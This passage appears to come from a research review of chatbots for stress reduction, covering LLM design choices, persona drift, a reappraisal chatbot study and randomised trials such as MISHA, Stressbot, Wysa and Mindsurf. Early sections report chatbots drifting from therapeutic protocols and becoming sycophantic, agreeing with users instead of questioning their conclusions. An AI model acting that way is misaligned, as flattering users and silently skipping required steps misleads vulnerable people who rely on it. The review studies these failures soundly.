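The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) describes one with sections on the chatbot's identity and limits, its task, and the current phase of the conversation. In a stress app, these might tell the model to act as a coach and not a therapist, to stick to one stressful situation, and to ask now about the most troubling thought. Such instructions can conflict. A model told to be supportive and to question gloomy conclusions may only be supportive, partly because of sycophancy, its tendency to agree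 with the user.

Retrieval means searching a collection of approved material and adding the best match to the package. In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) describe a Farsi-language chatbot they built with 27 exercises from a self-help method based on attachment theory. Ordinary code first rules out exercises that don't suit the user's stage in the programme. An LLM then picks the one that best fits the user's mood and history, and rewrites it for that person. If the LLM picks badly, the user gets an irrelevant exercise. Its rewriting can also alter an instruction that a clinician worded carefully.

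The LLM does not remember earlier sessions, so the software has to save notes and send them again, as MEM-STRESS did with its ring data. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, tested ARC, a voice chatbot that received a health profile of each user and summaries of earlier sessions. The 80 older adults who used it rated its personalisation at 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5. However, ARC's replies were only marginally closer in meaning to a participant's own notes than to other participants' notes on the same topic (d = 0.08). That measure could miss changes in pace or tone, but how personalised a chatbot feels to users is evidently a poor guide to how much it uses its memory. A mistake in a saved summary can also resurface in later sessions.

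Filters check both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. In the generative Woebot, classifiers screened each message for signs of danger and off-topic remarks before it could reach the LLM, and the software checked each reply for banned words and correct formatting before showing it. After the trial, Campellone and colleagues reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave a diagnosis or medical advice, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

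One reply passed even though it was tactless. A user had written only that they felt "hungover", and the chatbot answered that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". A filter for forbidden content will not catch a remark that is merely tactless, and it will not reliably catch a false statement that sounds reasonable.

### Drift and missing steps

In a long conversation, a generative chatbot may gradually stop following its system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research that found significant drift within eight rounds. This probably happens because the instructions have less influence as the conversation grows. A 500-word system prompt makes up 83% of the text the model receives when the conversation is 100 words long, but only 14% at 3,000 words.

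Repeating the rules during a conversation can help a chatbot follow them. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model exceeded its word limit on the second and third turns, then stayed within it again when the researchers repeated the rules on the fourth. The larger GPT-4.1 stayed within the limit throughout, so the choice of model also matters.

A chatbot might drift from its protocol as a stress exercise goes on. ARC appeared to do so in its physical wellness sessions, one of six session types, which covered activity, sleep and stress. About 3% of its turns departed from the protocol in the first tenth of these sessions, compared with 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. Viranda and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory because another LLM labelled the turns, and its labels did not agree well enough with those of human raters.

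They are more confident that ARC left things out. It delivered only about 54% of the required therapeutic components in the physical wellness sessions, against more than 90% in sessions that mainly asked about mood or memory. The conversations could still sound coherent, and a user who has never done the exercise cannot know that a step is missing. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about misunderstandings in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* A scripted chatbot that misreads a message gives a visibly irrelevant reply, whereas an LLM gives a fluent, plausible one that nobody has reviewed.

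ARC ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may follow a protocol better, but they still have trouble with timing. Lee and colleagues gave three newer models, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, scripted conversations in which a user withdrew or complained, and asked 22 mental health experts to judge their responses. The experts rated the responses only moderately effective and found that the models tended to move to problem-solving too early. In a reappraisal exercise, this would mean offering a more positive interpretation before the user has explained the problem.

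### Fixed steps with flexible wording

Many developers therefore combine the two designs. People write the sequence of steps, ordinary code tracks the current step, and the LLM words the questions, acknowledgements and requests for detail. This lets the LLM respond to what the user wrote, with less risk of departing from the sequence.

The software still has to decide when a step is complete. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), the LLM signals the program when it judges that the user has finished. One of the systems in *DeepSAGE* (2026) adds a check in code that stops a faulty signal from skipping several stages or jumping back implausibly, but this check would not catch a signal to advance one step too soon.

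The breakup chatbot *overit* divides the conversation into four phases and gives the model that writes the replies instructions for the current phase only. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) argue in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* that putting a whole protocol in a single prompt works badly, because models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows, and because a model that has to both comfort and challenge the user tends to comfort. A separate call to the LLM checks the last three exchanges against five milestones, such as whether the user has identified a limiting belief. The conversation cannot leave the second phase until the user has identified one.

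In a trial with 254 adults, breakup distress among those who completed the one-week follow-up fell by 9.2 points with *overit* and 3.7 points without it. The control group only filled in surveys, so the trial does not show whether the phases and milestones caused the larger drop.

Elahimanesh and colleagues tested the structure more directly. For eight days, 66 people used a staged chatbot, a chatbot with the same instructions in one long prompt, or GPT-4o without any therapeutic instructions. They rated the staged version as the most natural, at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.04 for the long prompt and 3.21 for plain GPT-4o. Its messages were also shorter, averaging 230 characters, compared with 409 and 635 for the other two. But the groups did not differ significantly on trust, empathy or satisfaction, and the study did not measure whether anyone felt less stressed. The staged version also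 had its own memory system and a better way of choosing exercises, so the differences may not be due to the stages alone.

Hybrids of scripts and LLMs can also reduce how much script experts have to write. *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (2024) reports comparable therapeutic results from an LLM given a full expert script and one given less than 40% of that material. The study had only 21 participants and ran for ten days, so it could easily have missed a difference.

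### Eleven questions about a stressful situation

*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026) applies the hybrid idea to everyday work stress. A chatbot based on GPT-4o took employees of a large US technology company through a single reappraisal session. The researchers fixed the order of eleven questions and left the phrasing and follow-ups to the model. Unlike *overit*, the chatbot received the whole sequence in one prompt.

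The table shows the questions in shortened form, with invented answers from an employee whose presentation has been moved forward.

| | Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the situation? | My manager moved my budget presentation from Friday to Wednesday. |
| 2 | Which part is most troubling? | I'll be presenting figures I haven't had time to check. |
| 3 | What are you thinking? | I'll get a number wrong. I should have started sooner. |
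| 4 | Which thought is most troubling? | If I get a number wrong, the team will stop trusting me. |
| 5 | What do you feel when you think this? | Anxious and a bit ashamed. |
| 6 | What do you do, and what do you avoid? | I keep reformatting slides, and I'm not answering my manager. |
| 7 | Summarise the trigger, thought, feeling and behaviour. | Trigger: the new date. Thought: one mistake will cost me their trust. Feeling: anxiety. Behaviour: fiddling with slides, avoiding my manager. |
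| 8 | Does the trigger justify such strong thoughts and feelings? | Not entirely. I corrected a figure in a meeting last year and nobody minded. |
| 9 | How would you respond if you saw it as a challenge, not a threat? | I'd work out which five numbers matter and check those first. |
| 10 | What new perspectives would let you see an opportunity here? | I could show my manager a draft tomorrow and get help with the weak parts. |
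| 11 | How might this change your reactions in future? | When a date moves, I'll ask what I can leave out. |

The first seven questions separate the new date, which is a fact, from the employee's prediction of losing the team's trust. Question 8 tests that prediction against evidence, and the next two ask for another way of looking at the situation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put reinterpretation last because it is hard to re-examine a thought before describing the feelings and behaviour that go with it.

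If the employee had answered the first question with "work is a nightmare", a fixed form would have gone straight to question 2. The LLM could acknowledge the frustration and ask what had happened. But it could not suggest at question 10 that the employee show the manager a draft, because the researchers had instructed it not to give advice or supply reframings. They wanted users to reach such insights through their own reflection.

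Another argument for this restriction is that the model lacks the employee's knowledge of how the manager reacts to unfinished work, so a reframing it suggested could be based on a guess. But someone who can't think of another perspective gets only more questions. One participant complained of "lots of validation" and would have preferred a challenge.

To limit drift, the prompt instructed the model to draft a reply, check whether it fitted the theme of the current question, and revise it if it did not. This is inexpensive and requires no extra software, but it relies on the model to detect its own mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not systematically evaluate the chatbot's replies, so it is unclear how well the check worked.

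### Results and complaints

One hundred employees completed the session. On average, they took 23 minutes and wrote about 13 messages, only two more than the number of questions. Their average PSS-10 score beforehand was 21.3. The main outcome was situational stress, a single rating of the stress from one work situation. It fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. This drop of 0.29 is about 0.3 standard deviations, the same as if 29 of the 100 employees had moved down one step and the rest had not changed.

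The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of this came from the chatbot. Writing about the problem in a notebook for 23 minutes might have helped as much, and people who have just finished a stress exercise may feel they ought to report less stress. The results also exclude people who gave up partway through. Employees came to see stress as somewhat more useful, but two of the questions had directly asked them to view their problem as a challenge or an opportunity.

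Three automated measures showed less stress or negativity in employees' messages towards the end of the conversation. This is weak evidence that the employees felt better, because the chatbot starts by asking what is wrong and ends by asking about new perspectives, so their answers would probably sound more positive anyway.

Many participants liked the structure, and some compared it to journaling with prompts. Others found it scripted, evidently noticing the fixed sequence even though an LLM phrased the questions. One said the chatbot "wanted to ask certain questions as opposed to engage in conversation", and another had to answer questions they felt they had already answered. Participants also differed on the chatbot's expressions of empathy. One employee found a message "kind" despite knowing it was automated, while another called the imitation of empathy annoying. A developer could reasonably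 keep acknowledgements short and factual, and let the model skip questions the user has already answered.

Reappraisal also suits some situations better than others. One participant objected that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable, when the other team had already shown otherwise. In such a case the stress may be a fair response to a bad situation, and the employee may need practical help more than a new perspective.

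### When the aim is to calm the body

The same employee may open the app with a racing heart five minutes before the presentation. Eleven questions would take too long, and describing the problem again could make things worse. One participant in the reappraisal study disliked having to "relive the situation" for the chatbot. A breathing or muscle relaxation exercise fits this moment better because it acts on the bodily reaction and doesn't require the employee to explain the problem.

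The exercise should start after one tap, with at most one question beforehand. A recording or animation can set the pace, for example breathing in for four seconds and out for six, which makes six breaths a minute. A text conversation does this badly because the user has to keep reading and typing. The instructions are also nearly the same for everyone, so an LLM can improve little and might leave out a step.

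A chatbot can help people find a suitable exercise. According to Headspace (2025), its chatbot Ebb talks with users about how they feel and recommends meditations and mindfulness exercises from the company's library. In this design, the model mostly varies the conversation around the exercise, while the recorded exercise stays the same.

It is less certain that the conversation adds relief. *A Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent for a Mental Health Care App* (Danieli, Ciulli and colleagues, 2021) tested a chatbot for work stress that helped people name their emotions, notice where in the body they felt them, and try relaxation exercises. All 21 participants had weekly sessions with a therapist, and 11 also had the chatbot. After eight weeks, perceived stress had fallen by 5.5 points with the chatbot and 5.6 without it. The study was very small, and the therapy may have left little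 room for further improvement.

The employee has only five minutes, so it is safer for the chatbot to offer the breathing exercise first and then ask whether it helped. If the employee's worry about losing the team's trust returns that evening, the chatbot can ask the eleven questions then.

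## Trials of stress apps and scripted chatbots

Many stress apps work without any AI, so the effect of apps in general is the baseline that an AI feature has to beat.

### How much apps lower stress

*Efficacy of mental health smartphone apps on stress levels* (Linardon, Firth and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 69 randomised trials of mental health apps in general. It averages the trials' results, giving more weight to the more precise trials. Across 78 comparisons between an app and a control group, the average effect on perceived stress was g = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.34). After correction for small-study bias, the effect fell to 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19).

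Multiplying an effect size by the standard deviation of PSS-10 scores, usually around 7, converts it into points. An effect of 0.27 is about 1.9 points out of 40, or roughly a one-step change on two of the ten answers. An effect of 0.10 is about 0.7 points, less than one step on one answer. If scores follow a bell curve, 61% of app users end up less stressed than the average person in the control group with an effect of 0.27, and 54% with an effect of 0.10 (50% would mean no benefit).

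Small-study bias is the tendency of small trials to report larger effects than big ones. One cause is selective publication. A trial with 30 people in each group reaches statistical significance only if the measured effect happens to be about 0.5 standard deviations or more, and significant results are easier to publish. Published small trials therefore tend to be those with large effects.

Linardon and colleagues corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which starts from a chart of each trial's effect against its precision. The points should form a symmetrical funnel, with large trials close to the average and small ones scattered widely on both sides. If small trials with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap. The software removes the most extreme small trials from the fuller side, recalculates the average, and repeats this until the rest look symmetrical. It then puts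 the removed trials back and adds an invented mirror image of each one. If the average after trimming is 0.10, a small trial with an effect of 0.60 gets a counterpart with an effect of −0.40. The corrected estimate is the average of the real and invented trials.

The trials that trim-and-fill adds are only a guess at what is missing. Small trials may also find larger effects because they more often use a waitlist or recruit keener participants, and trim-and-fill can then correct for unpublished studies that don't exist. About 68% of the variation in the app trials' results reflected real differences between trials rather than chance. The corrected figure of 0.10 is therefore rough, but it gives good reason to think that 0.27 is too high. An app maker could reasonably promise an average benefit of at most about one or two points on the PSS-10.

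Apps with stress monitoring had smaller effects than apps without it. Monitoring itself might do harm, for instance by reminding people how stressed they are. But apps were not randomly assigned to include monitoring, and Linardon and colleagues found that the gap depended on two other features of the trials, small samples and inactive control groups. Both tend to inflate effects. If they inflated the effects of apps without monitoring more, monitoring would look worse even if it made no difference. Linardon and colleagues suspect that low-quality trials explain the gap. The small biofeedback trial by Fuhrmann and colleagues did compare two versions of one app, but its results were too imprecise to show whether monitoring makes a difference.

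A more recent synthesis by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review and Bayesian network meta-analysis on the efficacy and potential*, covered 63 trials of mobile stress programmes with 20,454 healthy or nearly healthy adults. It was designed to rank 19 kinds of self-administered programme against one another, so it does not replace the average of 0.27. A network meta-analysis ranks programmes partly through shared comparisons. If one programme beats a waitlist by 0.4 and another by 0.3, the first is estimated to be 0.1 better, even if no trial has compared them. General stress management programmes, problem-solving therapy and mindfulness meditation ranked highest. Zhu and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that human support or mobile technology improved results, but caution that their analysis had limited power to detect such differences.

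Other recent studies focus on particular groups. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Stress Management in Pregnant Women* reports a pooled effect of 0.45 from 19 studies. In *A randomized controlled trial into the effectiveness of a mobile health application*, 214 autistic adults were assigned to either the stress app SAM or a waitlist. The effect on perceived stress was 0.27, the same as the uncorrected average for apps in general.

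### Reviews of chatbots disagree

*Effects of AI Conversational Agents on Stress Reduction* (Von Ahlefeldt, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) covers 34 controlled studies of chatbots, 29 of them randomised. Its subtitle calls it a meta-analysis, but it gives no pooled figure because the reviewers judged the studies too different to combine and described them one by one instead. Thirteen of the chatbots used CBT, seven used mindfulness, and only four used an LLM. About half of the studies found a significantly larger drop in stress with the chatbot than in the control group, and the rest found no significant difference.

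Counting significant results is a poor way to judge whether chatbots work. The typical randomised trial in the review had about 100 participants. If every chatbot had a true effect of 0.3, trials of that size would detect it only about a third of the time. If no chatbot had any effect, about one trial in 40 would still show a significant benefit by chance. The observed success rate of one half is far higher than that, which suggests that some chatbots reduce stress, but selective publication could also have raised it.

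Stress was the main outcome in only about six of the 34 studies (17%). Researchers who measure stress as one of several outcomes usually choose their sample size to suit a different one, and they can more easily emphasise whichever outcome improved. Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues also count one trial as a success because stress fell within the chatbot group, but it might have fallen without a chatbot.

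Reviews that did pool their trials reached conflicting results. Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Lau and colleagues that found no significant effect of AI-based psychotherapeutic programmes on stress. *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* (2025) covers 15 trials with 1,974 people aged 12 to 25. After adjustment for publication bias, the effect on stress was 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.20. The trials therefore do not rule out an effect as large as the corrected average for apps in general.

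Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, looked at trials in people aged 15 to 39 and found a clear benefit. Six trials measured stress, and their pooled effect was 0.41 (0.31 to 0.50), with no sign that results varied between trials by more than chance. That effect would be a difference of almost three points on the PSS-10.

However, one of the six trials, by Haug and colleagues, dominates this estimate. It had a far larger sample than the others, tested a chatbot that also targeted substance use, and measured stress with a single question. When Feng and colleagues leave this trial out, the pooled effect is 0.56 with a much wider confidence interval (0.36 to 0.76), which suggests that the trial supplied roughly three-quarters of the statistical weight. Feng and colleagues did not test for publication bias in the stress results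 because six trials are too few for a useful test.

The analysis of overall distress included 21 trials, enough to check for publication bias. One test suggested bias, but trim-and-fill added no missing trials and left the estimate almost unchanged, which shows how much a correction can depend on the method. In the same review, chatbots did not significantly outperform active controls. A chatbot may well be better than nothing for stressed young people, but these reviews give little reason to think it is better than an ordinary app.

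### Four trials of scripted chatbots

The individual trials show why results differ so much. Of the four discussed here, the trial of MISHA, a scripted coaching app for Swiss students, had the most favourable results. The app has sessions on relaxation, unhelpful thoughts, time management and exam anxiety, and a library of audio exercises. In *A Chatbot-Delivered Stress Management Coaching for Students (MISHA App)*, Ulrich, Lienhard and colleagues (2024) advertised for stressed students but did not require a minimum stress score. They randomly assigned 140 people to the app, which takes 24 to 54 days, or to a 40-day waitlist.

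Among the 98 students who completed both surveys, average perceived stress fell from 28.4 to 24.2 with MISHA and from 28.4 to 27.6 on the waitlist, an effect size of 0.60. These totals look very high because Ulrich and colleagues, by their own account, scored each answer from 0 to 5 instead of the usual 0 to 4. The effect size does not depend on this choice, but the raw scores are not comparable with those of other studies.

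Only 42 of the 70 students in the MISHA group completed the final survey, compared with 56 of the 70 on the waitlist. If students who found the app useless were more likely to leave, the result is too favourable. Ulrich and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that included everyone they had randomised. They estimated that MISHA lowered stress by about 12%, still a significant difference, but they assumed that students who left did not differ systematically from those who stayed. Nearly nine in ten participants studied psychology, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Those who finished also listened to an average of 87 minutes of relaxation recordings, which could have helped without any chatbot.

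Stressbot's benefit was smaller and brief. *Low-effort internet intervention to reduce students' stress delivered with Meta's Messenger chatbot* (Maciejewski and Smoktunowicz, 2023) describes an attempt to reach students in an app they already used. The seven-day scripted programme aimed to strengthen students' confidence in their ability to cope. On the first day, for example, students recalled a stressful situation they had handled well, and on the fifth they planned how to get around obstacles to using the same approach again. The researchers assigned 372 Polish students to Stressbot or a waitlist.

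Right after the programme, stress on the PSS-4 was lower in the Stressbot group (an effect of 0.33), but a month later the groups no longer differed. Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues place the benefit at three weeks, but the students answered the first follow-up survey after about one week. Maciejewski and Smoktunowicz also lost many more people from the chatbot group, with 98 completing that survey compared with 146 on the waitlist. The short-term benefit remained when they assumed that the missing students had done worse. Students completed 47% of the programme on average, and doing half of a week's exercises is probably too little to change how people cope for long.

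*Effects of a Chatbot-Based Intervention on Stress and Health-Related Parameters* (Schillings, Meißner and colleagues, 2024) tested a far more demanding program and found no effect on stress. Its scripted chatbot, ELME, offered two sessions of 10 to 20 minutes every day for three weeks, with exercises in mindfulness and in noticing bodily sensations. The 118 participants all scored at least 14 on the PSS-10 and had no diagnosed mental disorder. Half got ELME, and the others only answered questionnaires.

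Changes in PSS-4 scores were almost identical in the two groups, both after three weeks and at a follow-up three weeks later. However, the standard error is large enough that ELME could have lowered or raised stress by up to about half a standard deviation by the follow-up. Mindfulness and the use of reappraisal increased more with ELME. The difference in reappraisal may be partly because the ELME group started somewhat lower and had more room to improve.

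*Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases* (MacNeill, Doucet and Luke, 2024) reports a randomised trial of Wysa with 79 Canadians who had arthritis or diabetes, 68 of whom were included in the analysis. Half used Wysa for four weeks without access to human therapists. The others received no intervention and did not know that the study involved an app, so they had no reason to be disappointed at missing out.

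Depression scores fell by 3.4 points out of 27 with Wysa and by 0.3 without it. Anxiety also improved significantly more with Wysa, but stress did not. Stress scores on the PSS-10 fell from 19.0 to 17.1 in the Wysa group and from 17.5 to 17.4 in the control group. The difference of about 1.8 points is close to the 1.9 expected from Linardon and colleagues' uncorrected average, but the trial was too small to distinguish such an effect from chance. The contrast between mood and stress is therefore less sharp in the scores than in the significance tests.

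The improvement in mood may not be dependable either. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* randomised 76 patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy. Their depression scores changed by about 2.6 points both with and without Wysa. Thirty patients dropped out, so this evidence is also weak, but it is a reason not to rely on one small positive trial.

None of the four stress trials gave the control group another app, and none compared a chatbot with the same exercises in a plain menu, so they cannot show whether conversation adds anything. Testing that would require a much larger trial. For an 80% chance of detecting an added benefit of 0.2, researchers need about 390 people in each group, and for 0.1 they need about 1,570. An added benefit of 0.1 would double the corrected average for apps, but a trial the size of Stressbot's, the largest of the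 four, would probably be too small to detect it.

### Is stress harder to change than mood?

Researchers have studied chatbots for depression and anxiety much more thoroughly. Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, analysed 39 randomised trials, most of which tested chatbots that choose from stored replies. They found an effect of 0.31 on depression and 0.28 on anxiety, but judged 35 of the trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms.

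These effects are often larger than the effects on stress, but the pattern is less regular than it appears from comparing headline figures. In the table below, positive numbers favour the chatbot. The Wysa figures are the difference in improvement divided by the standard deviation at the start of the trial, and the other figures come directly from the publications.

| Evidence | Stress | Depression | Anxiety |
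|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled trials, ages 12 to 25 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Pooled trials, ages 15 to 39 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Sohn and colleagues' pooled trials | Not pooled | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| MISHA trial | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Wysa trial in chronic illness | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

In the MISHA trial, stress improved at least as much as depression, and in Feng and colleagues' review the effects on the two were about equal. Among 12- to 25-year-olds, anxiety improved as little as stress. Any explanation for a weaker effect on stress has to account for these exceptions.

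MacNeill and colleagues suspect that the PSS-10 understated Wysa's benefit for stress because it covers the past month, while their depression and anxiety questionnaires covered only the past two weeks. They are probably right, but Stressbot produced a measurable difference after only a week, when most of the month covered was before the programme. That benefit disappeared at the later survey, which covered almost exactly the month after the programme and should have been the better test.

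Schillings and colleagues avoided the long recall period by also asking participants twice a day how they were coping at that moment. They found no effect on these ratings either, although participants in the ELME group answered only 48% of the prompts. Momentary ratings can detect a benefit. In *App-based mindfulness meditation reduces stress in novice meditators*, 138 university employees either received the meditation app Headspace or were put on a waitlist, and answered questions five times a day during several four-day periods. Headspace users reported less stress by the second week.

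Random error in the questionnaires explains even less. Noise in a short scale spreads out the scores, which shrinks the effect size. The four PSS-4 items in the Stressbot trial had an internal consistency of about 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error. That much error would reduce a true effect of 0.30 to about 0.27. In the Wysa trial, the PSS-10 was as consistent as the depression questionnaire.

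Active controls cannot explain why apps affect stress and mood differently, because participants in a trial have the same control group for every outcome. They could explain why some trials find smaller effects than others, but ELME and Wysa did not significantly reduce stress even compared with no treatment. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between types of control group for depression or anxiety, but Feng and colleagues found one for overall distress. It therefore remains unclear whether the type of control group affects results, and a positive result against a waitlist still deserves some suspicion.

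Mild starting levels are a more plausible explanation, because someone who is hardly stressed has little room to improve. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in non-clinical samples. They suggest that this could partly be because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average. But that should happen equally in both groups of a randomised trial, so it would not by itself make a chatbot look better than the control condition. The differences between samples may well be real, in which case stress apps may benefit their intended users less, since most of them don't have a disorder.

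The four stress trials do not follow the same pattern. Schillings and colleagues selected people for stress and found no effect, while Ulrich and colleagues set no minimum stress score and found the largest effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more stressed people benefit more, because the minimum score of 14 is only slightly above the German average of 12.57 and the trials differed in many other ways. A trial could test the idea properly by recruiting people with a wide range of stress scores and using a preplanned analysis to check whether those with higher scores benefit more.

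A chatbot also cannot remove most causes of stress. A student who learns to question gloomy thoughts still has exams to take, and a person with arthritis still has the pain. The PSS-10 partly reflects such pressures, for example through an item on whether difficulties are piling up, whereas a depression questionnaire covers symptoms such as tiredness and trouble sleeping. ELME's users reported more mindfulness and reappraisal but no less stress, as expected if their circumstances had stayed the same. The high rank of problem-solving therapy in Zhu and colleagues' comparison is also consistent with this explanation, since that therapy deals with the problem itself.

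Stressbot fits less well, because it lowered stress for a short time mainly by making students more confident, even though they still had exams. Perceived stress depends partly on how well people feel they can cope, so it can change even when their situation doesn't. Researchers could test how much the situation matters by giving one group a chatbot that helps people act on the cause of their stress, such as by drafting a request for a later deadline, and another group a chatbot that works only on their thoughts.

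Imprecise evidence may also explain much of the apparent gap between the effects on stress and on mood. Sohn and colleagues included 38 trials for depression, while Feng and colleagues included six for stress, one of which had most of the statistical weight. With so few trials, a true effect of around 0.2 on stress could easily produce both MISHA's success and ELME's failure. Until larger trials with stress as the main outcome are done, a small average benefit from scripted chatbots, similar to that of other apps, is more plausible than a medium effect or none.

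## Trials of apps that use generative AI

Generative chatbots are more flexible than scripted ones and might therefore reduce stress more, but few randomised trials of them have measured stress. The largest such trial tested Mindsurf, a commercial app that combines CBT exercises with an LLM-based chatbot.

### The Mindsurf trial

In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) describe a trial with 1,964 women in Mexico. They used Facebook and Instagram advertisements about emotional well-being to recruit women aged 18 to 50 without high incomes or graduate education. Participants had to score at least 3 out of 12 on a short screening questionnaire for depression and anxiety, so the sample was more distressed than the general public.

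Half the women got free access to the full app immediately, and the other half got it after six months. The app has a mood diary, self-assessments, audio and guided exercises, and the AI agent, which can hold an open conversation or direct the user to an exercise. The agent bases its replies on material it retrieves from a curated mental health collection.

The main outcome was an index that combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Averaged over surveys at one, two and six months, the index was 0.29 standard deviations better in the app group. That figure covers everyone assigned to the app, including the 13% who never downloaded it. At six months, 82% of the women answered the survey, and the rate was almost the same in both groups. Uneven dropout is therefore a much smaller problem here than in the MISHA and Stressbot trials.

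Severe symptoms were also less common with the app. About 10% of the control group had severe depression and 16% had severe anxiety, and the shares in the app group were 2.7 and 2.3 percentage points lower. This is reassuring for the group as a whole, but some women may have got worse while a larger number got better.

The app did not replace therapy either. In the control group, 15% of women had seen a psychologist or other therapist in the previous month, and access to the app raised this share by 5 percentage points, or 35%. The increase came mainly from women who had moderate or severe distress at the start. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the app made symptoms manageable enough for these women to seek help. By their estimate, the extra therapy explains at most 5% of the improvement in mental health.

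### What happened to stress

The trial's registration, *Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2025), lists the PSS-4 as one of four primary outcomes, so the researchers did not choose stress as an outcome after seeing that it had improved. The women's average PSS-4 score at the start was about 10 out of 16.

| Survey | App group still using the app that week | Control group's average PSS-4 | Effect of the app on PSS-4 | Effect on the mental health index |
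|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56% | 9.16 | −0.56 points | 0.31 |
| 2 months | 36% | 9.00 | −0.83 points | 0.32 |
| 6 months | Just under 10% | 8.62 | −0.44 points | 0.25 |
| All three | | 8.94 | −0.63 points | 0.29 |

The average effect of 0.63 points is less than a one-step change in the answer to one of the four questions. It equals about 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly 1.5 points on the PSS-10. The large sample makes the 0.63-point estimate fairly precise (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.76). High stress, which the researchers defined as a score of at least 11, affected 22% of women with the app and 29% of women without it.

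Over six months, stress fell by about 1.9 points in the app group and by 1.4 points in the control group, which had no app. Roughly three-quarters of the app group's improvement would therefore have happened without the app.

The effect on stress was smaller at six months than at two, and the difference was statistically significant. The effects on depression and anxiety hardly changed. One possible reason is that the app helped women cope but did not remove the causes of their stress.

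Mindsurf's effect on stress, 0.22, is also close to the average for ordinary apps, which is 0.27 before correction for small-study bias and 0.10 after it. Its result is more trustworthy than those of most trials behind these averages, but it is not evidence that apps with an LLM work much better. The comparison is only rough because the trials differ in participants and control groups.

The mental health index improved by 0.21 in women with mild distress, 0.42 in those with moderate distress and 0.28 in those with severe distress. The women with mild distress most closely resemble the usual audience for a stress app, so that audience might benefit less than the trial's main result suggests.

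Mindsurf may be worth its price even if the benefit is small. Angelucci and colleagues put the cost at about one US dollar per user per month when institutions buy access in bulk. They also estimate that women with the app missed 0.08 fewer days of work a week, or about two days over six months.

### A benefit that outlasted use

In the first week, 82% of the app group used Mindsurf. By six months, hardly anyone still used it, but much of the benefit remained. Women with six months of access used the app for an average of 242 minutes in total.

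To test whether longer access would help, the researchers randomly chose half of the app group after three months to keep the full app for another three months, while the other half kept only the mood diary. Those with longer access had used the app for 68 minutes (39%) more by the end but were no better off. Their stress was 0.41 points lower than the control group's, compared with 0.47 points lower for women whose full access had ended. On the mental health index, the confidence interval rules out an added benefit of more than about 0.10 standard deviations.

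Angelucci and colleagues think that women learned useful habits early and then no longer needed the app. Women in the app group did report more breathing exercises, writing about their feelings, setting boundaries and regular sleep routines. Better sleep and healthier behaviour statistically accounted for 34% to 48% of the improvement in mental health. But people who feel better also tend to sleep better, so these figures do not prove that the habits came first.

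A less favourable explanation is that the women improved partly because they expected the app to help. Those who used it most did not benefit more than the others, which is consistent with either explanation. The extension was a weak test of the app's content, because few women were still using the app by then. Still, it suggests that a user who has had the app for three months gains little, on average, from paying for three more.

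### Expectations and self-reports

All four questionnaires in the index are self-reported, and the women knew whether they had the app, so they might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers checked for this by telling a random subset what the study was testing, which did not increase the app's measured effect. Women more inclined to give socially desirable answers did not report larger benefits either.

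These checks are unusually thorough, but they mainly address the wish to please researchers. The women's own expectations could still have affected the results, because the control group had no other app.

Angelucci and colleagues also argue that some of their outcomes are hard to fake. One is sleep duration, which they calculated from reported bedtimes and waking times. It increased by about ten minutes a night. Another is how fast participants can name the colour of emotionally charged words. The app group was faster after one month, but not at two or six months, so this task adds little evidence of a benefit.

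BiotechHunter's *Evaluating the Impacts of a Well-Being Mobile App in Mexico* reproduces another University of Texas registration, for a study of an LLM-based CBT app with 4,000 participants and three months of access. The study differs from the Mindsurf trial in sample size, length of access and start date, so it may well be separate. If so, its results will be a useful direct check on Mindsurf's.

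### ChatMind against ChatGPT

Many stressed people already have access to ChatGPT, so makers of purpose-built chatbots need to show that theirs work better. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports the closest test so far. The three-week trial divided 147 English-speaking adults into three groups. The first was asked to have nine sessions with ChatMind, a generative chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, in which users set a goal and look for a small step towards it. The second was asked to treat ChatGPT as an AI therapist and have nine conversations with it about whatever was bothering them. The third group received no intervention.

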